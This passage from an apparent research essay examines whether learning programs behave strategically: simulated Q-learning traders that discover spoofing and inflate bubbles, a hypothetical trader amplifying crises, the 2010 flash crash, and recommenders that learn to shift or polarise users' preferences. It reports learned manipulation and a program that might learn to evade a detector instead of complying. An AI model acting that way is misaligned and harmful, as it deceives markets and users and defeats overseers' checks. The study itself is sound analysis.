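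The simpler Q-learning programs behaved differently. The programs that made bubbles had an explicit planning component that predicted how present trades would affect later opportunities. The researchers built in this ability to plan, whereas the Sokoban network developed planning on its own, but the trading programs learned without being told that trend-followers were worth exploiting. The scheme is strategic because it makes money only through the trend-followers' reactions. A direct test would be to replace the trend-followers, after training, with investors who ignore past prices, let the programs adapt, and check whether the bubbles stop.

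Goldstein considers these experiments a good guide to real markets because a program can't detect that it is in a simulation and change its behavior. This avoids a problem with experiments on people, but the simulated market can still be unrealistic. In the first study, programs tried each order size about 1.3 million times at random, and a run took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, around the clock, that would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years. No fund would pay for that much random trading in a live market. As Dou and colleagues point out, funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, so what the programs learn depends on how realistic the simulator is.

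### Fake orders and bent benchmarks

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. A trader who wants to sell might enter large buy orders slightly below the current price. Others see what looks like strong demand and pay more. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Regulators treat this as illegal.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports a simulation in which a Q-learning trader discovered spoofing without being steered towards it. The paper first showed that a known spoofing strategy and an honest strategy could both make money in its simulated market, as could a Q-learning trader that had a restricted list of actions and did not spoof. The trader that discovered spoofing had the full list of actions and was rewarded only for profit.

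The unrestricted trader earned about as much as the known spoofing strategies and far more than the honest ones. A spoofing detector that scored sequences of 20 actions gave it an average of 0.755. Like the delivery program that refused hard orders, this program needed only the right actions, a reward that counted the profit, and, in its case, other traders whom fake orders could fool. It didn't need a concept of deception. To confirm that it was exploiting those traders, an experimenter could make them ignore orders that haven't traded yet, then let the program adapt. If it kept placing and cancelling large orders, something else would explain the behavior.

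Restricting the list of actions was an effective safeguard here, but it gave up the extra profit, and a firm's competitors might not accept the same limit. A firm could also subtract the detector's score from the reward. As with Ofria's digital organisms, that could favour any manipulation the detector missed, so someone would have to check the results with a method not used in training.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) uses reinforcement learning to model traders who spoof and examines what encourages them to do it. The model may help regulators predict when spoofing is profitable. But it starts with a manipulator rather than showing a program discover manipulation, so it is weaker evidence that a program built for ordinary trading would become a manipulator.

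A learner could similarly be rewarded for manipulating a benchmark, a published price or rate that other contracts use to calculate payments. Suppose a fund holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every cent by which a share's average price in the last ten minutes of the day exceeds $50. Buying heavily in those minutes might raise the average by 5 cents and lose $20,000 on the shares. The contract would pay an extra $50,000, leaving the fund $30,000 better off. A program rewarded for the fund's total profit could learn to do this every day, while one rewarded only for its own share trading would learn to avoid it, because its reward would reflect only the $20,000 loss. Keeping the contract out of the reward is therefore a simple safeguard, as long as nobody later adjusts the program's settings to improve the fund's total result.

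### A brittle trader and a disruptive one

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall gave a speech about what might happen if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), described two imaginary programs, "Val" and "Flo".

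Val estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from that. It is better at this than people, so investors move money to it and to programs like it. Prices become more accurate in normal times. But a tiny change in the data could flip its signal from "buy" to "strong sell", much as an invisible change to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. A sudden change in the economy could also leave it relying on patterns that no longer hold. If most of the money in a market follows similar models, they will all go wrong at the same time. Hall compared this to LTCM, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998.

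Flo instead studies other traders to predict what they will have to buy or sell. Hall worried that such a program might learn that it profits most when markets are unstable, and so learn to make shocks worse. This tendency could stay hidden until a crisis.

Val would be dangerous without being strategic. It could be a pure predictor with a trading rule attached, and the harm would come from many copies reacting alike. Flo involves agency, and the bubble-making programs are the closest example so far. But those programs had countless chances to practise, whereas real crises are rare, so a program that learned only from live trading would have few chances to discover that amplifying a crisis is profitable. A program trained on simulated crises could have as many chances as its designers wanted, so the choice of simulator could matter more than the amount of live experience.

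Hall proposed testing trading programs in simulated markets alongside other learning programs, and stress-testing them for a hidden tendency to amplify shocks. He also suggested training them to follow regulators' rule books, much as Anthropic uses a written "constitution" to train its language models. For a Q-learning program, designers would have to turn each rule into a forbidden action or a penalty. Hall recognised that a program might still learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply.

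He made clear in 2024 that he was describing possible future systems, not anything he saw in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was simulating AI risks with a focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

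The warnings became more prominent in November 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could cause collusion, increase volatility and threaten liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price). Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns about AI agents that respond to the same information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These warnings concern what could happen as firms give such systems more independence, and are not findings that a program has manipulated a market.

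### What trading firms run

The software in use seems to be much simpler than Flo. Hall's speech summarises a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, of proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was widespread among them, but it was mostly linear and logistic regression, standard statistical methods for making predictions from past data. The inputs included the balance of buy and sell orders, recent price trends and volatility. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future.

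Hall also understood that firms were using deep learning to find new trading signals, then putting those signals into more traditional and predictable programs. This leaves less room for learned manipulation, because people still write the rule that places the orders. People could still design a program to manipulate the market, and many firms following the same signal could still cause harm.

The AFM survey is at least two and a half years old, and there are signs of change. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, that some digital platforms offer trading bots trained this way, and that leading hedge funds are adopting more AI. But an order type that learns when to execute a trade has far fewer options than a program that chooses what to trade and how much, so these examples are weak evidence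 of how many firms run programs capable of the simulated schemes. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms. Without such data, they can't tell from a suspicious price pattern whether a learning program, a fixed rule or a person produced it.

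## Do flash crashes show agency or only feedback?

In a flash crash, prices fall steeply within minutes and then mostly recover, often without news that would explain either movement. A trader who profits from panic could cause one on purpose. A feedback loop, a process that grows or dies away because its output returns as its input, could also cause one without anybody planning it or gaining from it.

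### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent nearly five months reconstructing the best-known flash crash. According to their summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traders were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders for E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

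At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

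| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7% |
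| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

By the time of the pause, waiting buy orders for E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had been buying cheap E-minis and selling shares, so the fall spread to the stock market. There, many firms' systems stopped automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened. Many firms then reduced the amount they offered to trade, or stopped trading altogether.

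Some sell orders found no real buyers and went through at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post only because they have to quote a price. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. By then, E-minis had been trading again for more than two minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them all. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

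### How trading volume became selling

The staff's explanation centres on the 9% rule. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then start passing contracts back and forth, so that volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though nobody new wants to own a contract. Its designers used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but volume was an unreliable measure that afternoon.

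The program's own sales can feed this loop. If a contract that it sells changes hands nine times within a minute, that adds nine to the volume, and 9% of nine is about 0.8. Each sale therefore triggers another 0.8 of a sale, which triggers 0.64, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,

so an initial 1,000 sales become 5,000. With a ratio of 0.9 they would become 10,000, and with 0.95 they would become 20,000. At a ratio of 1 the loop would never die away. The fund's program had only 75,000 contracts to sell, so in its case the loop could bring sales forward but not add to them. The rest of the market had no such limit. Falling prices also set off stop-loss orders, for example, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level.

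*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated a similar ratio for E-minis, counting price changes instead of sales. Its model treats some price changes as responses to outside news and the rest as responses to earlier price changes. The ratio is the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak of the crash, which raised the total number of price changes per outside event from about 3.6 to 20. On 27 April, when prices fell by a similar amount after a cut in Greece's credit rating, the ratio didn't change significantly. This is good evidence that the market was mostly reacting to itself on 6 May and mostly reacting to news on 27 April.

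Filimonov and Sornette also found that the ratio rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as automated trading spread. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, dispute this rise. They allowed aftershocks to arrive up to days after the original change, and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. On their account, automation made the market react to itself faster but not more. This dispute has less effect on the contrast between the two days in 2010, because the same method produced both figures.

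### Did the selling program cause it?

Jayanth Varma, a finance professor in India, called the idea that misleading trading volume made the program sell faster "pure speculation". In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (Varma, 2010), he complains that the staff never demonstrated the loop in a simulation, and that data at one-minute intervals can't show whether prices fell or orders vanished first.

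CME Group (2010) defended the seller by pointing out that the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. That doesn't rule out the feedback loop, because a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will account for only 4.5% of the current minute's if volume has doubled. CME Group's better argument is that more than half of the program's sales took place while prices were rising. Judging by the staff's figures, the program sold roughly 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and 7,000 a minute after it, so whether fast selling pushed the price down also depended on whether anyone was willing to buy and hold.

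Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, supplied some of what Varma had asked for. They examined every E-mini order at one-millisecond intervals and built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market could set off a crash. They concluded that the staff's explanation fits the data, but warned that nobody can rerun the day and that analysts have no access to the programs that were trading.

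In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, who runs the market-data company Nanex, instead blames a trader who he says bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and then sold them all within 50 milliseconds, exhausting ten levels of buy orders. He suggests that this trader "may have been trying to make an impact". This is closer to a claim of strategy than the other accounts are, but a fast trader rushing to sell an unwanted holding could have produced the same burst of sales. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what else the trader held and whether the trader gained from the fall.

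### What the fast traders did

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. It selects the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and measures how those holdings moved with prices from second to second. The relationship during the price collapse was much the same as on the earlier days.

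The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes around the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fast traders could not absorb that difference, and apparently did not want to. They bought some contracts and soon sold them again, as they usually did, and the price fell further while they were selling. About 190 slower accounts that also bought and sold all day did change their trading pattern.

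If the fast traders had been exploiting the crash, their trading might have looked different during it. Finding no change is therefore some evidence against strategy, though it falls far short of a full intervention test. The analysis pools 16 accounts and covers only a few minutes. Any learning program had little time to adapt, and statistical tests can miss changes over such a short period. A program that had learned its strategy earlier and was then frozen would also show the same unchanging pattern as a fixed rule.

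The result is clearer for the fund's selling program, which did not respond when the crash changed how its actions led to payoffs. E-minis and an index fund that tracks the same shares usually move together in price, but this link broke down before the crash, as Bart Yueshen, who studied the selling fund's trades with Albert Menkveld, describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. At the worst point, E-minis were more than 1% cheaper than the equivalent shares. The program kept selling them anyway, at an estimated cost to its owner of between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. A system that was tracking its owner's losses would have slowed down or sold something else.

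### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader of E-minis. US authorities accused him of spoofing the market with fake sell orders. CFTC (2015) says he adapted an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program moved the orders with the price, keeping them at least three or four price levels above the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. The CFTC alleged that he ran this program for more than two hours just before the crash, putting nearly $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

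The official claim about causation was modest. The CFTC's head of enforcement, quoted in elEconomista's *UK speed trader arrested over role in 2010 flash crash*, held Sarao significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was "one of the conditions that led to the flash crash". Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In a proposed settlement that CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he also admitted the regulator's allegations, including that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini price on 6 May 2010.

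Aldrich and his co-authors think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They did find the imbalance, but it was in orders far from the current price, and orders that far away had little or no relationship with later price movements. They can't rule out that other firms' programs were monitoring those distant orders and withdrew because of them. Sarao's admission in a settlement doesn't resolve this, because he could know no better than anyone else what the rest of the market would have done without him.

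The question of agency depends more on where the strategy came from than on whether Sarao contributed to the crash. He worked out how other traders would respond to fake orders and had a program carry out his plan. The program followed the price at a fixed distance and would have done so even if every other trader had ignored it. Even if prosecutors were completely right about him, the events of 6 May would show a person behaving strategically with the help of a fixed rule. He probably didn't plan a crash, either. Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen one, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.K. trader linked to 2010 flash crash* reports that the US government put his profit for the day at almost $900,000.

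### Later accidents and their causes

News reports often group later market accidents with the 2010 crash, but their causes differ.

| Event | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | A broker sent over 4 million orders to fill 212 | Software fault |
| US government bonds, October 2014 | Yields swung across a range of 0.37 percentage points in 12 minutes | Probably feedback, though not fully explained |
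| Sterling, October 2016 | The pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes and soon regained much of it | Feedback in a thin market |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | The bank sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake | Human error |
| Cryptocurrencies, October 2025 | Exchanges closed over $19 billion of traders' positions in about a day | Feedback among fixed rules, after bad news |

Knight Capital's order-routing software contained a function that the firm no longer used. A code change in 2005 had broken it, so that it couldn't detect when an order had been filled. According to SEC (2013), the firm installed new code incorrectly in late July 2012, and on 1 August some customers' orders triggered the old function. For 45 minutes, the software kept sending orders to fill requests that it had already filled, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal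 system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The software was simply failing to count the orders it had filled, though from outside it might have looked determined to buy at any price.

The bond market's swing on 15 October 2014 is harder to classify. Weak retail sales figures came out about an hour before the sharpest movement, after which the number of waiting orders shrank and trading surged, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The magazine CFO reports that during the sharpest movement, banks offered few or no trades for several minutes and fast trading firms often traded with themselves. A firm can do this to create a false impression of activity, but it can also happen by accident when the firm runs several programs. Five government bodies investigated together and found no single cause. They called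 their findings preliminary, according to the legal news service JD Supra, so feedback is a reasonable but not established reading of this event.

Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people were trading. Central banks that investigated the fall found several contributing causes, including automatic selling by banks that had to offset their risk on currency options as the pound fell. A pause in futures trading may have worsened the fall this time, because some programs relied on futures prices and stopped quoting without them.

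The Citigroup case began when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly typed an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $189 billion went to a program designed to sell large orders in portions through the day, which it began to do. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion had been sold. Share prices in several European countries had dropped briefly by then.

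The cryptocurrency crash is the purest example of feedback among rules. Suppose a trader puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of a coin. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange's program sells the coins shortly before that point to protect the loan. The sale lowers the price a little further, perhaps enough to trigger a sale for someone who put up $12 of the $100, and then for someone who put up $15. In October 2025 the initial fall followed President Trump's threat of much higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Each exchange's rule for these forced sales was public and made sense for any one loan.

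### Why feedback is the better explanation

These accidents can all be explained without a program that had learned to cause them. The 2010 selling program's record of losses shows that it fails the intervention test. Knight's software would have kept losing money until somebody stopped it, and the programs that close cryptocurrency loans sell at the same threshold whether or not selling makes things worse. The fast traders of 2010 and 2014 are a less certain case, because no investigator has published a test of their programs, some of which may have contained learned parts. But their usual practice of not holding much for long is enough to explain what they contributed.

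The five-second pause is another small piece of evidence against manipulation. A program that was profiting by driving the price down might have been expected to start again when trading resumed, but the price rose while the fund's program sold faster. A manipulator might already have taken its profit and stopped, however.

Flash crashes do show how dangerous simple programs can be. E-minis lost 1.7% in 15 seconds, too fast for anyone to understand what was happening or intervene. The markets were also tightly linked, so a problem in one contract in Chicago led to a consulting firm's shares trading at one cent in New York. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that the links between markets had made the disruption worse. A great deal of harm came from rules that the programs' owners had each chosen for ordinary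 reasons. Giving such programs more ability to learn would add a new risk without removing this one.

### What evidence of a deliberate crash would look like

Profit alone would be weak evidence of agency, because someone makes money in every crash, if only by luck. The evidence would be stronger if a program had repeatedly built up a position that gained from a fall, sold in a way that made the fall more likely, and then bought back near the bottom. An investigator would also have to check that no person had written that sequence into the program, as Sarao did with his fake orders. If the program learns, the investigator could compare its old versions. If the early versions did not sell this way and later ones did so more often after each profitable fall, the strategy was probably learned.

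The best evidence would come from running the program in a simulated market and changing how other traders respond. Suppose it sells 1,000 borrowed contracts at an average of $99. Other traders panic and sell too, and it buys the contracts back at an average of $94, making $5,000. The testers then replace the panicking traders with patient ones who buy whenever the price dips. Now the program has to buy back at $99.50 and loses $500. If it stops selling this way after retraining in the new market, and starts again when the panicking traders return, then it was selling because of the panic it could cause. That would make it a real example of Hall's imagined trader that learns to amplify shocks. If it kept selling in both markets, it would be following a rule, even if that rule had once made money.

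The account records from 2010 are detailed enough to reveal a suspicious position built up before a crash. The simulated test would need copies of the programs and the data and rewards used to train them, all of which trading firms keep secret.

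## Do recommender systems learn to change the people they serve?

A video app or news feed may gradually change what its users like. Its recommender system could therefore earn more clicks either by finding items that suit a person's tastes or by moving those tastes towards items that are easier to supply.

### Why foresight changes the choice

Suppose a recommender can show a user item A or item B. A gets a click 60% of the time and doesn't change the user's tastes. B gets a click 50% of the time at first and 90% of the time afterwards, because seeing it once gives the user a taste for it. Over ten showings, A gets 6.0 clicks on average, while B gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. A system that considers only the next click picks A, while one that maximizes total clicks over ten showings picks B.

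It doesn't take much foresight. If the showings continue indefinitely, B is worth more than A when

0.5 + 0.9γ / (1 − γ) > 0.6 / (1 − γ),

which holds for any discount factor γ above 0.25. With γ at 0.25, a click two showings away counts for only 6% of a click now.

A short-sighted system can also end up showing B by accident. If it shows B once while experimenting, the user's chance of clicking on B rises to 90%. B is then the best choice for the next click, so the system keeps showing it, creating a feedback loop. Only the far-sighted system gives up a tenth of a click at the start in order to change the user, which makes its behaviour strategic.

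### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study changes in a system's inputs that are caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news site that recommends inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions may then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

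An incentive can be present without having any effect, if the learner has no way to discover that the behaviour pays. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. The obvious way to hide an incentive to change users is to set γ to 0, since changing users pays only later. To find out whether that works, they built a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
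|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next step's reward by a whole point. A program that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the programs did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was unchanged and each copy still counted only the present reward, yet large populations often learned to cooperate. A copy that had been cooperating benefited from its own earlier moves, so it scored well and the selection step spread it. Q-learning with γ at 0 sometimes learned to cooperate even without selection, doing so 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually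 matched its last one, so it attributed the reward for its earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its actions. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the ordinary level, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where it stayed as high as 20%.

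It did not work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones of equal accuracy. Less accurate ones did not, perhaps because exploiting the shift takes some skill.

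### When a prediction changes its target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ for the error on one case Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

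PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice, so a model can lower its error either by predicting people better or by making them more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a video feed. Half the users are football fans. Before the feed exists, 70% of fans and 30% of the others would click on a football video. The model predicts a rate of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others. Its predictions affect what people see and therefore what they like, so the true rate becomes 0.5 + μ + εθ for fans and 0.5 − μ − εθ for the others. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

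The first model learns from the old data and predicts 70% for fans. Using it raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining on the new data raises the prediction to 74%, which moves the truth to 74.8%, and so on until both reach 75%. This is the stable point, where further retraining changes nothing:

θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25.

But it isn't the best point for the predictor, which is

θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

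Here the model predicts that 83.3% of fans will click, but only 76.7% do. Its average squared error is still lower than at the stable point, 0.183 compared with 0.188. The exaggeration makes people more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

Ordinary retraining never finds the exaggeration, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. A company could find it by testing several models on live users and keeping the one with the lowest error afterwards. Retraining is a feedback loop, whereas this comparison selects models partly by their effects on people.

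Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the error function is smooth and bowl-shaped and people respond only weakly to the model, retraining settles at a stable point close to the best one. When people respond more strongly, the results can be much worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable point can be the worst possible one for the predictor. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with no stable point, which can happen when a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, a music service might promote a song whenever predicted interest exceeds 50%, play it until listeners tire of it, drop it, and promote it again once their interest recovers.

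### Experiments on simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to measure and discourage the changes that recommenders cause in users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulated users had preferences that could point in any direction around a circle. The researchers made users' choices less random in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' preferences there. They judged the items that users chose by three standards: the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

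| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted recommender | Far-sighted recommender | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, though less. For the last column, Carroll and colleagues rewarded the recommender for doing well by all three standards. This largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30%. They call that reduction slight, but a platform that depends on advertising might disagree.

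A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The network correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total score across the three standards, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. Its estimates are good enough for comparing designs before release, but not for certifying that one is harmless.

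Using a random feed as the baseline is also debatable, since a random feed influences people too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on both the total change in a person's preferences and the change at each step, again relative to a baseline. According to the paper, though, the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define tampering by what amounts to an intervention test. A recommender exploits tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected users' later preferences.

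In their simulation, a Q-learning program recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more partisan, which some research on social media supports. A "strong left" user at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest, and the chance of a click could rise to at most 75%. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks if the user's click rate stayed the same. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the rate to 75%, showing those first and left-wing articles afterward would get about 17.

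The program learned to divide the session roughly into three stages. In the first quarter it mainly identified which side the user was on, in the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and in the second half it mostly showed articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did this for both left-wing and right-wing users, including users who were not in its training. The centrist user was a partial control because recommendations could not polarise that user, and the program recommended what that user already liked.

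The polarising plan did only slightly better than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Yet training produced the plan each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. So a learner can pursue manipulation even when the gain is small.

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rule by which tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change tastes. The experiments therefore show that a learner can find and use such a rule, but not how much a feed changes real people's tastes or whether a learner could detect that effect among the other influences in a person's life. The learners also had few options, with three news sources in one study and six mixes of content in another, while a large platform chooses among hundreds of millions of items.

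### What platforms have described

The clearest commercial case is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a program that learns to shorten the time until a user next opens the app. It minimises

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the gap after the present visit, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. With γ at 0.95, a gap 13 visits later still counts for about half. In a live test, users opened the app 0.45% more often than under a standard tuning method, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. Kuaishou then launched the program fully.

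This is a long horizon, but the program has only coarse control over what people see. Other models predict how likely a user is to finish, like, share or comment on each video, and the program only sets the weights on eight such predictions. It may learn that giving more weight to comments brings some people back sooner. It can't directly make the app show someone right-wing videos for a week, so a plan like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would be hard for it to carry out.

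YouTube has also experimented with long-term value. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live test in which using estimates of long-term value significantly raised engagement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another YouTube system that improved through a series of live tests, with changes in viewing time below 1%. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports significant gains on a system with a billion users.

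*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest used reinforcement learning to train a recommender to maximise engagement over a whole session. In a test on a video platform, the number of videos users watched for longer than ten seconds rose by 16%. The recommender was trained on simulated users, built from an existing model that predicts immediate reactions, and each simulated session ended when the user left. It could therefore learn to exploit a mood or a passing interest, but not a change in taste that takes months. Ben Ayed and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as still scarce on the largest platforms.

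A system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily look ahead. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, uses reinforcement learning to make daily updates to a program that suggests search terms, but according to *AIGQ* (2026), those updates reward the program for clicks.

The platforms mostly publish data on engagement and retention. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

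### Audits and field experiments

Researchers outside the platforms have mostly studied politics and satisfaction. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

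The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the ranking did not always match what people said they wanted.

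These ratings record reactions to single tweets at one moment. Academics working with Meta looked for longer-lasting effects in election studies published in 2023. During the 2020 US campaign, they switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. According to Milli and colleagues, this had no significant effect on hostility between the parties over periods of up to three months. In another experiment, the academics reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources and also found no effect on polarisation.

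That is good evidence against a large, quick effect on individuals. It doesn't rule out effects on everyone at once, because people who switched feeds still saw posts by people who had learned which posts the ranking promotes. Switching to a chronological feed is also an imprecise test, since that feed can still contain many hostile posts.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a more precise treatment. A browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model picked out posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms. The extension pushed these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

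People felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts, and 2.5 degrees colder when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, but the margins of error are almost as large as the effects, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling and had faded by that survey. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds.

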